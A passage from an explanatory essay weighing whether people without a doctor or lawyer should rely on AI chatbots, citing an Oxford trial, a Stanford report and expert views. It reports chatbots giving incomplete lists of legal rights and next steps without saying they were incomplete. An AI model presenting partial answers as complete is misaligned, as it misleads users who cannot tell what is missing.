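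Others say people should go to a professional for the decision itself. Naheed Ali, a Florida physician whom Tanatarova interviewed, describes AI as a good place to prepare for an appointment "and a poor place to end one". Ali says people should never use it to stop, change or double a medicine without asking a pharmacist or doctor. Adam Rodman, who researches medical AI at Harvard, recommends using a chatbot just before or after seeing a doctor, but discourages people from using one to decide whether they are having an emergency. The Stanford students concluded that chatbots could not yet replace professional legal help. They had seen chatbots give incomplete lists of rights and next steps without saying the lists were incomplete, so an inexperienced user could believe that nothing was missing.

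The two sides disagree less than these quotations suggest. Rodman says language models could be "the best tool for patient empowerment ever invented" if people use them appropriately, and the Stanford report praises chatbots for being free, available at any hour and easier to understand than legal documents. They disagree mostly about what a person with no appointment should do with the answer, since advice to prepare for a visit doesn't help someone who won't have one.

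Wachter's argument depends on what the person would do otherwise. Few people have no other source of advice. In the Oxford trial, people without a chatbot, who mostly used a search engine or the NHS website, did at least as well as those with one. That is evidence against the claim that chatbots, at least the 2024 models in the trial, are better than the free alternatives. Nobody has tested whether they are better than asking a distant relative. The trial also took place in the UK, which has a trusted national health website. Someone whose search results are full of clinics selling treatments may gain more from a chatbot.

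The argument for seeing a professional first also has a weakness. It is based on the harm from bad advice and leaves out the harm from having none. The lawsuits and news reports are all about people whom AI allegedly misled, some of whom had access to care. Scientific American describes a 75-year-old Seattle man who died of a treatable leukaemia after reportedly refusing treatment because of AI-generated evidence that he had a rare complication. Better access to doctors would not have prevented his death. Nobody keeps a similar record of people without a doctor whom a chatbot correctly sent to hospital. Cait DesRoches, who heads OpenNotes, a non-profit that promotes patients' access to their records, doesn't want people to avoid chatbots, but said of them, "I don’t think we have any idea how well it works for average patients."

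Without better evidence, it makes sense to treat claims a person can settle differently from those they can't. Someone with no doctor, lawyer or adviser can check a dose limit, the text of a statute or a sum almost as well as anyone else, so Wachter's view is hard to fault for those claims. When they can't settle a claim, they can often choose an action that would be safe even if the chatbot were wrong. The woman with the sore knee can try paracetamol, if she is able to take it. The tenant can file within the year, and the homeowner can keep part of the $10,000 in a savings account.

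That approach fails when waiting could be dangerous, because then there is no cautious choice to make at home. Rodman also distrusts chatbots most in these cases. In the US, not having a regular doctor matters less then than it does for a sore knee, because federal law requires nearly all hospital emergency departments to examine anyone who comes in, whether or not they can pay. The hospital may still send a bill.
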